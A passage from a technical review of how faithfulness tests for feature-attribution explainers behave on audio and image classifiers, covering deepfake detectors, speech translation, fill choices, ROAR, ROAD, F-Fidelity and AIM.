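| Gradient times input | 0.37 / 0.32 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.33 / 0.58 |
| Plain gradient | 0.41 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.36 |

LRP was best or tied for best in every column. Some of its inventors worked on both this study and the 2018 one. The plain gradient clearly beat integrated gradients and gradient times input when the team added waveform samples, so the paper is not quite right that these three explainers kept the same order throughout, with the plain gradient last.

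Integrated gradients scored 0.34 for adding samples and 0.67 for adding time-frequency units, with the same network and clips. Vielhaben and colleagues warn against comparing scores between columns, because each kind of removal creates its own artefacts and the network may respond to those. The higher score therefore may not mean that integrated gradients explains time-frequency units better, and it is safer to compare explainers within one column.

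Sometimes only one kind of unit can reveal the cause of a network's predictions. The team trained another digit network on data in which only the spoken zeros had added background noise. The network labelled 98% of noisy clips "zero", whatever the digit. The noise runs through the whole clip, so no short stretch of time contains the cause. LRP's attributions over time looked much like those for a normal network, apart from some relevance in the silent parts at the start and end. Its attributions over frequency, however, were concentrated below 50 Hz, where this noise is strongest.

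### Speech deepfakes

Detectors of synthetic speech score each recording and use a threshold to label it genuine or fake. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studied a detector with an equal error rate of 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019, a standard test set, and 10.8% on In-The-Wild, which has more realistic recordings and newer fakes.

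They compared their own method, GATR, which combines attention with gradients, to Grad-CAM and two methods that approximate Shapley averaging, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. They replaced between 10% and 90% of each waveform with random noise of the same strength as the recording, starting with either the most or the least relevant moments. They chose noise because the detector had been trained on noisy speech. The table gives the area under the equal error rate curve.

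| Explainer | ASVspoof, most relevant first (high is good) | ASVspoof, least relevant first (low is good) | In-The-Wild, most relevant first | In-The-Wild, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.9 | 7.1 | 32.8 | 26.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.4 | 10.6 | 39.8 | 23.3 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.2 | 6.7 | 42.4 | 18.2 |
| GATR | 14.6 | 2.2 | 25.8 | 12.7 |

The two areas differ in the right direction for all four explainers on both datasets, so every explainer did better than chance. Grinberg and colleagues prefer GATR because it scored best on most of their measures. But if we subtract one area from the other, as some of the image studies do, GradientSHAP comes first on both datasets, with differences of 17.5 and 24.3, compared with 12.3 and 13.0 for GATR.

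The main reason given for distrusting GradientSHAP is its result on recordings that mix genuine and faked speech. A good explanation of the label "fake" should mark the faked stretches, so they serve as a rough reference for checking each method. GradientSHAP gave the faked stretches less relevance than the genuine ones, while the other three methods gave them more.

The published scores make this failure look larger than it is. For each explainer, the paper reports how far its average attribution in each kind of speech lies above or below its overall average, rescaled so that the largest deviation is 1. For GATR the figures are +1.000 for faked speech and −0.703 for genuine speech. Deviations from an average must cancel out, so if f is the faked share of the audio,

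f × 1.000 = (1 − f) × 0.703,

and f is about 0.41. An explainer that gave every moment the same score would therefore place about 41% of its relevance in the faked stretches. GradientSHAP placed 40% there, Grad-CAM 42%, GATR 44% and DeepSHAP 45%. These are averages over recordings, so the comparison with 41% is only approximate, but none of the four seems far from a uniform map. GATR did better on a measure that looks only at the highest scores, with 51% of them in the faked stretches.

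The answer key has the same weakness as the outlines of planted shapes, because a detector might rely only on the joins between real and synthetic speech or on a few faked sounds.

Grinberg and colleagues also counted how often the label stayed the same after they multiplied each waveform by its heatmap, which turns down the volume of low-scored moments. With GATR, the label stayed the same for 99.8% of ASVspoof recordings and 93.8% of In-The-Wild recordings, compared with 88.2% and 54.1% for DeepSHAP. A good explanation should produce few label flips in this test, because the marked parts remain. However, like the recovering rate in the backdoor tests, this measure favours maps that mark a lot of the recording.

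Equal error rates can hide label flips, because the tester finds a new threshold after each change. For example, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, used integrated gradients to explain three detectors. Three researchers annotated the highest-scored moments in 100 recordings, and the team then masked the kinds of sound that seemed to matter. For one detector, AASIST, these were mostly silences and background noise. Masking the silences raised its equal error rate only from 4.1% to 5.1%, but at the original threshold it accepted 99.99% of fakes as genuine. The masking had shifted nearly all scores towards "genuine" while keeping their order mostly intact.

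The same removal looks harmless by one measure and severely damaging by the other. The fill probably causes part of the shift, because the team replaced most of each silent moment's internal representation with an average from genuine recordings.

### When the output is a sentence

Flips are harder to count when a network can write any text. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied speech translation from English into French, Italian and Spanish. A French translation of "I am curious" needs either the masculine *curieux* or the feminine *curieuse*, and the English words don't determine which, so the network may use the speaker's voice. The team wanted to know which parts of the spectrogram made the network produce one form, the target, rather than the other, the foil.

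They built on *SPES* (2024), a method that divides a spectrogram into segments, sets random subsets to zero and records how the probability of a word changes. In its own deletion test, *SPES* beat a method that scores features individually by 21 points in speech recognition and by up to 6.6 points in translation. But *SPES* identifies the evidence for a word appearing at all, and most of that evidence is unrelated to gender.

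The usual way to compare two words is to subtract the foil's change in probability from the target's:

(p(t) − p̃(t)) − (p(f) − p̃(f)),

where t is the target, f is the foil and p̃ is the probability after masking. Conti and colleagues instead measured the change in the target's share of the two:

p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) − p̃(t) / (p̃(t) + p̃(f)).

Suppose the target has a probability of 0.90 and the foil 0.01. Masking one segment makes the word unintelligible, and the probabilities fall to 0.09 and 0.001. Masking a second segment instead hides the pitch of the voice, and the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.30. The difference formula scores the first segment 0.80 and the second 0.59, so it ranks the first higher. The relative formula scores them 0 and 0.32, which correctly ranks the pitch segment higher for a question about gender.

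To test these explanations, the team removed the highest-scored parts of the spectrogram and measured two things:

coverage = outputs with either form / all terms,

flip rate = outputs with the other form / outputs with either form.

The flip rate and coverage need to be considered together. Suppose an explainer marks the whole word, and deleting the marked parts ruins 98 of 100 translations. If the remaining two change gender, the flip rate is 100%, but coverage is 2%. If an explainer marks only silence, coverage is near 100%, but the flip rate is near zero. When an explanation of the choice of gender is good, deleting the parts it marks should change the ending of the translated word but keep the word itself.

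In a test on 975 terms from English talks translated into French, deleting just 2% of the spectrogram reduced coverage to below 20% with the difference formula, whereas with the relative formula coverage was still above 30% after 20% had been deleted. Deleting the top 5% then turned more than 70% of the remaining feminine terms masculine, while the share of masculine terms that became feminine levelled off at about 30%.

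Conti and colleagues suggest that masculine forms may be the network's default. If no particular sound triggers them, no deletion would produce a feminine form. The singing detector had a similar imbalance: "sing" was much easier to produce than "no sing". But a masculine default would also make the 70% weaker evidence for the explanations. If the network falls back on masculine forms whenever the voice is unclear, deleting other parts of the spectrogram might also turn feminine terms masculine. The paper doesn't report a test with random deletions, which would show how often this happens.

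The flip rate also applies to a changing set of terms, because it excludes those that drop out of coverage. At 30% coverage, a flip rate of 70% means that 21% of the original terms changed gender, and the terms still covered may have been easier or harder to flip than those that dropped out.

The imbalance between genders was similar for Italian and Spanish but smaller in other networks. In a larger network translating into Spanish, deleting the top 10% flipped about half of the feminine terms and slightly over 40% of the masculine ones. That network produced the correct form for only 53% of feminine terms, compared with 81% for the main network, so it may rely less on the voice.

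### Frequency bands in machine noise

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a network that detects faults in factory machines from their sound. The network is trained only on recordings of normal machines and then scores how unusual a new recording is. The researchers divided each spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 Hz wide, and set one band at a time to zero. They compared the change in the score with the average attribution in that band, using 200 test recordings for each of 14 types of machine.

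Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings of the bands are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Integrated gradients scored 0.53, Grad-CAM 0.54, SmoothGrad 0.40 and occlusion 0.88. With five bands, swapping the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth gives a score of 0.5, so a method that scores 0.53 ranks the bands better than chance but is often wrong about which one matters most.

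Occlusion's lead is hard to interpret, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge. The test removes whole bands in the same way that occlusion removes small patches. If the effects of small patches added up, the effect of removing a band would be the sum of occlusion's scores within it, and the correlation would be close to perfect by construction. The result suggests that the effects of small removals predict those of large ones fairly well on this network, which need not be true. It is weaker evidence about whether occlusion would also win a test with a different kind of change.

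The results behind these averages varied widely between machines. Grad-CAM's correlation ranged from −0.25 for a toy train to 0.92 for a toy car, and the low frequencies mattered a lot for fans and bearings but not for every machine. The low bands usually contain the most energy. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input, so it tends to give loud bands high scores even if the network doesn't rely on them. A ranking by energy alone, like the loudness order for AudioMNIST, would have been a useful baseline.

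It is also unclear which network some of these results describe. The paper says in one place that the team retrained the network without each band, and in another that it masked the band and compared the two outputs. Retraining does not show how much the original network relied on a band, because a new network can learn to use whatever is left. In the retraining experiment, removing the highest band raised performance on one of the two sets of machines from 73.5% to 76.8%, but lowered it on the other from 72% to 69%.

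### Nine training runs

If an explanation describes something stable about a task, training the network again should not change it much. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested this with wav2vec2, a widely used speech network. They fine-tuned it nine times from the same starting point with different random seeds. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, the speaker, and the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.9% on every task, and the nine networks almost always gave the same answer.

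For each recording and each pair of networks, A and B, the team compared the 20% of the input with the highest attributions:

overlap = |top 20% of A ∩ top 20% of B| / |top 20% of A|.

Unrelated rankings would have an overlap of about 0.2. Most overlaps for the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation (which removes one part at a time) were below 0.6. Integrated gradients usually did best and reached about 0.7 in one setting for gender. LIME was often barely above chance. It had to score 300 spans of 10 milliseconds in a three-second clip, compared with 20 segments on the singing detector.

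Adding up the scores within each word afterwards did not help. Having the explainer remove whole words from the start helped, but only for the spoken commands. No single word identifies a speaker or their gender, but a command may have only one word, such as "kitchen", that identifies the location. Every network then has to use that word, and an explainer that removes one word at a time is very unlikely to miss it.

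Shen and colleagues treat low overlap as a sign of unreliable explainers. This assumes that networks with the same architecture and nearly the same answers use the same parts of the input, which may be false. The three deepfake detectors in Staněk and colleagues' study had equal error rates between 4.0% and 5.3%, yet masking silence had almost no effect on one and severely degraded another's performance. The detectors had different designs, so the comparison is imperfect, but networks can evidently perform similarly while relying on different parts of the input.

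### Evidence in many places

Repeated evidence could explain both the low overlap and a label that doesn't flip. Suppose a network divides a recording into ten slices, each slice adds 1 to the score for "female voice", and the label flips when the total falls below 5. A tester then has to remove six slices to flip the label, whichever slices the explainer marks. Because the ten slices matter equally, the explanations from two training runs might each put any two of them in the top 20%. Their average overlap would then be 0.2, the same as chance, even if both explanations were correct.

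In a spoken command, by contrast, one word may contain all the evidence for the label. Removing 10% of the recording could then flip the label, if the explainer marked the right 10%. The flip rate therefore depends on how the evidence is spread across the recording as well as on the quality of the explanation.

The gender network that withstood the loss of 60% of its samples fits this account. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, two language models that answer questions about sound. When they masked random chunks of the audio, the answers stayed stable until more than 60% was missing. Redundancy in the sound may not be the only reason, since some of Audio Flamingo 3's answers may never have depended much on the audio. Even with all the audio masked, the model often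 produced reasoning much like its original, with an average similarity of 3.65 out of 5 on one benchmark.

Redundancy can also be too easy an explanation when masking has little effect. Staněk and colleagues concluded from heatmaps that one detector, CA-MHFA, relies on flaws in individual speech sounds. Masking the loudest speech sounds barely changed its equal error rate, from 5.3% to 5.2%. They suggest that the detector probably relied on other consonants and word boundaries instead. That is possible, but the heatmaps could also have been misleading. Masking these as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

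A model's label sometimes stays the same even when the tester changes the relevant sound. Morais and colleagues removed events from their artificial sound scenes, changed how often they occurred or reversed their order to change the correct answer to a question. The five models changed their answers in only 23% to 46% of these cases. Even an explainer that always pointed to the right event would therefore have a low flip rate if the tester altered sounds this way.

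The same models also gave different answers after 9% to 20% of changes that should not have mattered, such as a different background or volume. So a flip rate of 20% on such a model could be no higher than the rate for an irrelevant change.

### Changing the heatmap and keeping the label

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the label. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, did this with 100 recordings and three detectors of AI-generated music. Their attack searches for a small change to the sound that makes the new Grad-CAM or LRP map as different as possible from the old one. It penalises label changes and any noise that a model of human hearing predicts people would notice.

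The maps shifted visibly while the labels stayed the same. Median scores on a standard software measure of sound quality were between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 4.5, compared with about 2.8 for a simpler attack that did not account for human hearing. The paper reports no listening test. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than quiet acoustic music, probably because it hides more noise.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a heatmap as evidence that a song is fake. The new maps may still be faithful, because the network may reach the same label using different parts of the altered sound. A removal test on the attacked recordings could check this. If removing the newly marked parts lowers the score quickly, the network has changed which parts it uses. If only removing the originally marked parts has that effect, the attack has made the explainer mark the wrong parts.

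### No single best explainer for sound

Explainers usually find parts of a sound that matter to the network. LRP beat both random order and loudness on spoken digits, and all four explainers tested on deepfakes beat a random order. But which explainer does best depends on the task and the test. For speech recognition, *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) compared eight explainers on two large networks. The four that use the networks' attention had better deletion scores than LIME, integrated gradients and masking stretches of time, and the best of the four was the team's own method.

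The most consistent pattern is that removing a small part of a sound works well when the evidence is in one place, as with a command word or the coughs that Bolaños and colleagues planted in emotional speech. It works poorly for properties of the whole recording, such as the speaker's gender or steady background noise, unless the tester removes the right kind of unit. A short clip of noise still sounds like noise after half of it is removed, but removing all frequencies below 50 Hz could eliminate the evidence.

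## What replaces the removed part

A network needs a number in every pixel or spectrogram cell, so a tester has to fill the space left by a removed part, and the network responds to the fill as well as to what remains. The fill may itself look or sound like something. The altered input may also be so unlike the training data that the score drops whichever part the tester removes. The outline of the gap can also be informative, because a bird-shaped grey patch still looks like a bird.

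### How networks label a blank spectrogram

*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (September 2026) tested whether common fills are neutral for audio networks. It used 1,100 clips from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled recordings, with 50 from each of 22 classes such as dogs, rain and bagpipes. It tested three classifiers, each of which scores 527 kinds of sound. Two are versions of PANNs, a convolutional design, trained on the same data, one with SpecAugment, which blanks out strips of the spectrogram, and one without. The third, AST, is a transformer trained with SpecAugment.

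The team replaced the whole spectrogram with zeros, with the mean strength of each frequency over the clip, or with random noise scaled to that mean. The table gives the most common top class for each fill, with the average confidence in brackets.

| Classifier | Zeros | Mean | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | Silence (0.61) | Mains hum (0.69) | White noise (0.47) |
| PANNs without SpecAugment | Silence (0.33) | Buzzer (0.22) | White noise (0.34) |
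| PANNs with SpecAugment | Music (0.19) | Sine wave (0.51) | Static (0.23) |

Most of these labels are sensible, since a sound that holds every frequency steady is a kind of hum. Replacing a bark with the mean therefore adds a hum as well as removing the bark. The result also depends on the network. In PANNs, training with SpecAugment cut the confidence in "silence" for a zeroed spectrogram from 0.33 to 0.035, probably because zeros then appeared in training clips of every class and stopped being evidence for silence.

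### Scores that move sideways

The team then filled only part of each spectrogram, using 9,600 random masks per clip, and tracked the scores of all 527 classes. LIME and RISE use only the score of the class they are explaining, so they don't measure any effect on the others.

Suppose a network has just two classes, "dog" and "siren", and we use logits, a scale on which scores can take any value. A recording of a dog scores (2, −5), with "dog" first. The fully filled spectrogram scores (−6, −5), and a half-filled one scores (−2, −2). The line from the filled spectrogram to the original is d = (8, 0), and the half-filled version has moved by Δ = (4, 3) from the filled one. Its progress along the line is

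τ = (Δ · d) / ‖d‖² = (4 × 8 + 3 × 0) / 64 = 0.5,

and its distance from the line is

‖Δ − τd‖ = ‖(0, 3)‖ = 3.

The total movement is 5, so the off-line part is 3/5, or 60%. In an explainer that tracks only the "dog" score, half the recording gives half the score, which looks orderly. That score doesn't show that the mixture of bark and fill has started to resemble a siren, which neither the original nor the fill did.

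In the real experiment, the part of the movement off the line averaged 41 to 53% of the movement's length for AST and 67 to 77% for the two PANNs, depending on the fill. The percentages off the line and along it do not add up to 100%. In the example, they are 60% and 80%.

Even an ideal fill would produce some sideways movement, because real clips often contain several sounds. For example, a clip with a dog and rain might score (4, 4), and a perfectly neutral fill (0, 0). Masking only the rain should then give (4, 0), and 71% of that movement is off the line between the original and neutral scores.

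Comparing the two PANNs gives better evidence that the fill itself causes some of the off-line movement. With zeros, training with SpecAugment roughly halved how much this movement varied between masks of the same clip, and it greatly reduced the movement itself when little of the clip remained. With the mean or noise, it made little difference. The clips and masks were the same, so a good part of the movement under zeros came from how the network responded to unfamiliar blank areas.

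The study also casts doubt on using a fully filled input as the zero point of a scale. When AST received 2.5% of the original spectrogram, the score for the correct class recovered by about 36% with the mean fill and 52% with noise. Under a linear model like LIME's, the average recovery would be about 2.5%. And when noise replaced less than a quarter of the spectrogram, the correct class scored higher than for the untouched clip.

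The effect on an explainer depends on which masks it uses. For PANNs, the off-line movement was largest when about half the spectrogram was hidden, and RISE takes most of its samples near that level of masking. LIME gives more weight to lightly masked inputs, which caused the fewest problems for AST.

### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, and these reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

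Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester uses an explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test picture by importance, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the modified pictures. The lower its accuracy, the better the explainer. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting, across three datasets and 18 variants of the explainers.

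Retraining the model after removing features was first tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first, so removing features in that order should not change accuracy until all 12 are gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell earlier, which made the ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until all 12, or 75% of the features, had been removed.

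On photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random order, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad did not beat a random order either. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did much better than all of these.

These results don't show that the plain gradient is unfaithful, because a retrained network can learn to use whatever is left. For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, a correct explanation marks the snow. A network retrained on images with the snow removed would learn to recognise the animals instead, and its accuracy might barely fall. The correct explanation would then get a bad score.

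Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also note that accuracy may not fall if the same information is repeated elsewhere in the image, which is one reason they tested several levels of removal. A good ROAR score, meaning a large drop in accuracy, is therefore easier to interpret than a bad one.

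### Gaps that give away the class

Retraining creates its own problem, because the new network can learn to use the gaps as clues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explainer marks the object, so the tester removes pixels on that side. A retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the gap. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explainer gets a bad score.

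Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the removed pixels. With masks from one explainer, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells us about B:

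I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

Here x′ is the filled picture, C the class and M the mask. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure, and the second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last term is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the filled picture is known. If the fill is a flat colour, the mask can be recovered from the picture, so the last term is zero and the second term remains in full. If the fill hides the mask well, the last two terms nearly cancel.

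Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the direct neighbours average 120 in brightness and the diagonal ones 90, the estimate is 4/6 × 120 + 4/12 × 90 = 110. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to make the filled pixels harder to recognise as filled. Their test, called ROAD (RemOve And Debias), uses this fill and does not retrain the network.

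The table gives the rank correlations between different versions of the test for eight explainers on CIFAR-10.

| Rankings compared | Flat colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs. least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs. least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs. without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs. without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

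Retraining made little difference with the new fill, so the team recommends skipping it. Without retraining, testing one explainer took about 33 seconds instead of over an hour.

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage causes much of the disagreement between rankings when a flat colour replaces the removed part. I doubt that leakage is the only cause, because the second row of the table shows equally bad disagreement for the original network, which could not have learned what the masks mean. Unfamiliar inputs probably explain a good part of the disagreement.

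ROAD also leaves some disagreement. Rong and colleagues point out that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because an explainer can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

Interpolation also removes very little information when an explainer marks isolated pixels, and much more when it marks a solid region. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so interpolation can largely restore an isolated pixel from its neighbours.

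### The advantage of solid gaps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show how much the shape of the removed region matters in ROAR by comparing two random choices, scattered pixels and a single rectangle of the same total area. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy with 50% of the picture removed was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for a rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. Neither choice uses any information about the network, so a tester who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the rectangle was an excellent explanation.

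Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real explainers, which makes the removed regions more contiguous. Across three datasets, nine maps and three levels of removal, a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A second kind of smoothing did almost as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own explainer's maps brought their ROAR result level with that of Grad-CAM.

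Song and colleagues argue that these improvements can't reflect better knowledge of the network, because blurring a map without using the network cannot add information about it. Blurring adds no such information, but the higher scores could still be deserved. If neighbouring pixels matter about equally, blurring could make a noisy map more accurate, just as averaging ten noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature than one reading. The comparison of random rectangles with random pixels is stronger evidence of a bias, because there was nothing in those maps to improve.

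This casts some doubt on VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, the explainers that won in the original ROAR experiments. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the picture. Part of their lead may come from the shape of the regions they remove. Comparing them with the removal of random patches of a similar shape would help to show how much.

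### Fine-tuning on random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the leak by fine-tuning a copy of the network on inputs with parts missing. The parts are chosen at random, independently of any explainer, and make up at most a fixed share β of the input. The copy learns to handle gaps but can't learn to associate their shape with a class, and the tester can use the same copy for every explainer.

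During the test, they remove a random selection of the parts that the explainer marked, and never more than the copy saw missing in training. If the explainer marks s of n parts, the share of marked parts they remove is

α⁺ = min(α, βn/s).

Suppose a picture has 1,000 parts, β is 0.1 and the explainer marks 400 parts. With α = 0.5, the tester would remove 200 of them, but the limit lowers α⁺ to 0.25, so the tester removes only 100.

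Zheng and colleagues checked the test on maps whose correct ranking was known. They took one explainer's maps and made increasingly noisy versions, from no added noise to pure noise. A good test should rank these versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlation with this order when the tester removes the most relevant parts, with the sign set so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse.

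| Dataset and explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | Random removal without fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity scored best or tied for best in all four rows. In three of them, removing a random selection without fine-tuning also gave a perfect score. Fine-tuning made a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity still fell noticeably short of a perfect score.

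In that row, plain removal and ROAR both scored the noisier maps higher. For plain removal, this is probably because noise breaks up Grad-CAM's solid gap into many small ones, which disturb a network more if it wasn't trained on them. ROAR's result is harder to explain, because ROAR tends to score maps with solid gaps higher. Zheng and colleagues suggest information leakage or training that failed to converge. Leakage would be plausible if Grad-CAM's gaps follow the outline of the object.

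F-Fidelity still measures a fine-tuned copy of the network, which may rely on different parts of the input than the original does. The check also shows only that the test can detect added noise, not that it can correctly choose between two good explainers that work in different ways. Zheng and colleagues tested images, sensor readings and text, but no audio. For text, plain removal usually worked just as well, so they recommend first measuring how well a network performs on inputs with random gaps, and using the simpler test if it performs well.

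### Adversarial values as fill

A test can also leave the content in place and alter it slightly. The label flip rate, from 2021, is measured by copying parts of an adversarial perturbation into a clean spectrogram. Later tests have used adversarial values in removal-style curves.

In the test by Nieradzik and colleagues, which undoes one-level brightness shifts, a random order came last in all 15 combinations of dataset and network. With deletion, it came last in only two of them, and on average it scored slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better).

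Their curves were also much steadier. As a tester restores a picture, the probability of its class should rise or stay the same. It did so in 97% of steps with adversarial values, compared with about 65 to 67% for insertion. Nieradzik and colleagues take this as evidence that their altered pictures stay close to the training data. The pictures are close in pixel values, but they are still unusual inputs for the network, which misclassifies them and rarely misclassifies ordinary photographs.

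AIM, the May 2026 test by Hsieh and colleagues, makes a stronger change. It attacks the whole input in ten sign steps, with the size limit set so that the network's accuracy on fully attacked inputs falls to about chance. It then copies attacked values into the clean input 5% at a time, once from the top of the explainer's ranking and once from the bottom. The score is the average gap between the two accuracy curves, divided by the accuracy lost when the whole input is replaced.

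A random ranking should score zero. On pictures, it scored 0.000 when the removed part was replaced with adversarial values (AIM), −0.001 with zeros and 0.022 with interpolation. On spectrograms, the scores were 0.001, 0.002 and 0.088. AIM did better than interpolation on both, but zeros did just as well as AIM. Zeros were clearly a problem only on EEG, where a random ranking scored between 0.046 and 0.126.

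Zeros have a different drawback: they reduce accuracy a lot wherever they are placed. Averaged over the replacement levels in the test, setting random parts of an image to zero removed 76% of the accuracy that could be lost, compared with 53% for adversarial values. That leaves less room for a good explainer to do better than random selection.

Hsieh and colleagues also measured how closely the two removal orders agreed in ranking the explainers. They report that AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings (5 of 9 for images, 8 of 12 for audio and 17 of 27 for EEG), although their detailed audio results give it 9 of 12. But on ImageNet, interpolation was more consistent on all three networks. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a fill that leaves useful information behind can also produce consistent rankings.

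The choice of fill changed which explainer won on sound:

| Input | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Absolute gradient | Absolute integrated gradients | Absolute integrated gradients |
| Spectrogram | Absolute SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |

The plain gradient scored highest on spectrograms with interpolation but only 0.003 with adversarial values, about the same as a random ranking. It is still informative, but it ranks cells with large positive values first and those with large negative values last. The attack can exploit both equally well by moving them in opposite directions, so replacing either end of the ranking does similar damage and the score is close to zero. Taking absolute values puts all the sensitive cells at the top and raises the score to 0.427.

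AIM needs access to the network's gradients, and Hsieh and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks and fairly small datasets.

### When the explainer and the test share a fill

Many explainers also replace parts of the input, and a test that uses the same fill as an explainer will tend to favour it. For example, a network might add two inputs, f = x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 4. Replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 10, and replacing x₂ with zero lowers it by 4. If the fill is instead the dataset average, say 9 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the drops are 1 and 3. An explainer that uses zeros therefore ranks x₁ first, while one that uses averages ranks x₂ first. Each ranking passes a test with the same fill and fails a test with the other. Both rankings are correct about the network, because they measure the effects of different changes.

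Gradient methods can have the same advantage without filling anything in. The tests on photographs suggested that sign-step attacks favor absolute gradients. Zeros should instead favor methods that multiply the gradient by the input, as integrated gradients does with a zero baseline, because setting part i to zero lowers the output by roughly xᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient. The AIM results on waveforms fit this well. With zeros, absolute integrated gradients scored higher than the absolute gradient (0.302 versus 0.108). With adversarial values, it scored lower (0.174 versus 0.261).

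Even two adversarial fills can produce different rankings of explanation methods. Nieradzik and colleagues ranked SmoothGrad and the plain gradient first and second on images and put Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages a variant of Grad-CAM over noisy copies, well behind. AIM ranked Smooth Grad-CAM++ first, scoring it 0.538, against 0.404 for SmoothGrad and 0.362 for the plain gradient. The two studies share two datasets and three networks. Attack strength is a plausible reason for the difference, because gradients predict small changes best.

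*Mask-Induced Displacement* avoided faithfulness scores because of this circularity. A less drastic option is to repeat the test with several fills and see which results hold for all of them. In the waveform experiments, taking absolute values improved the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients under all three fills, so that finding doesn't depend on a chance match between explainer and test. On spectrograms, however, taking absolute values improved the plain gradient only when the fill was adversarial, and made it worse with interpolation and zeros.

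## Whether the tests agree with one another

Two sensible tests can rank the same explainers differently, as the two tests with adversarial fills did for Smooth Grad-CAM++, and there is no correct ranking to check them against. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires about anxiety, for example, so they distinguish validity from reliability. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. One whose reading jumps by twenty kilograms from one minute to the next is neither. Checking reliability can therefore expose a bad test even when nobody knows the right answer.

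### Photographs as judges

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to removal tests. They treated each photograph as a judge who ranks the explainers by their test scores on that photograph. To measure how far the judges agreed, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

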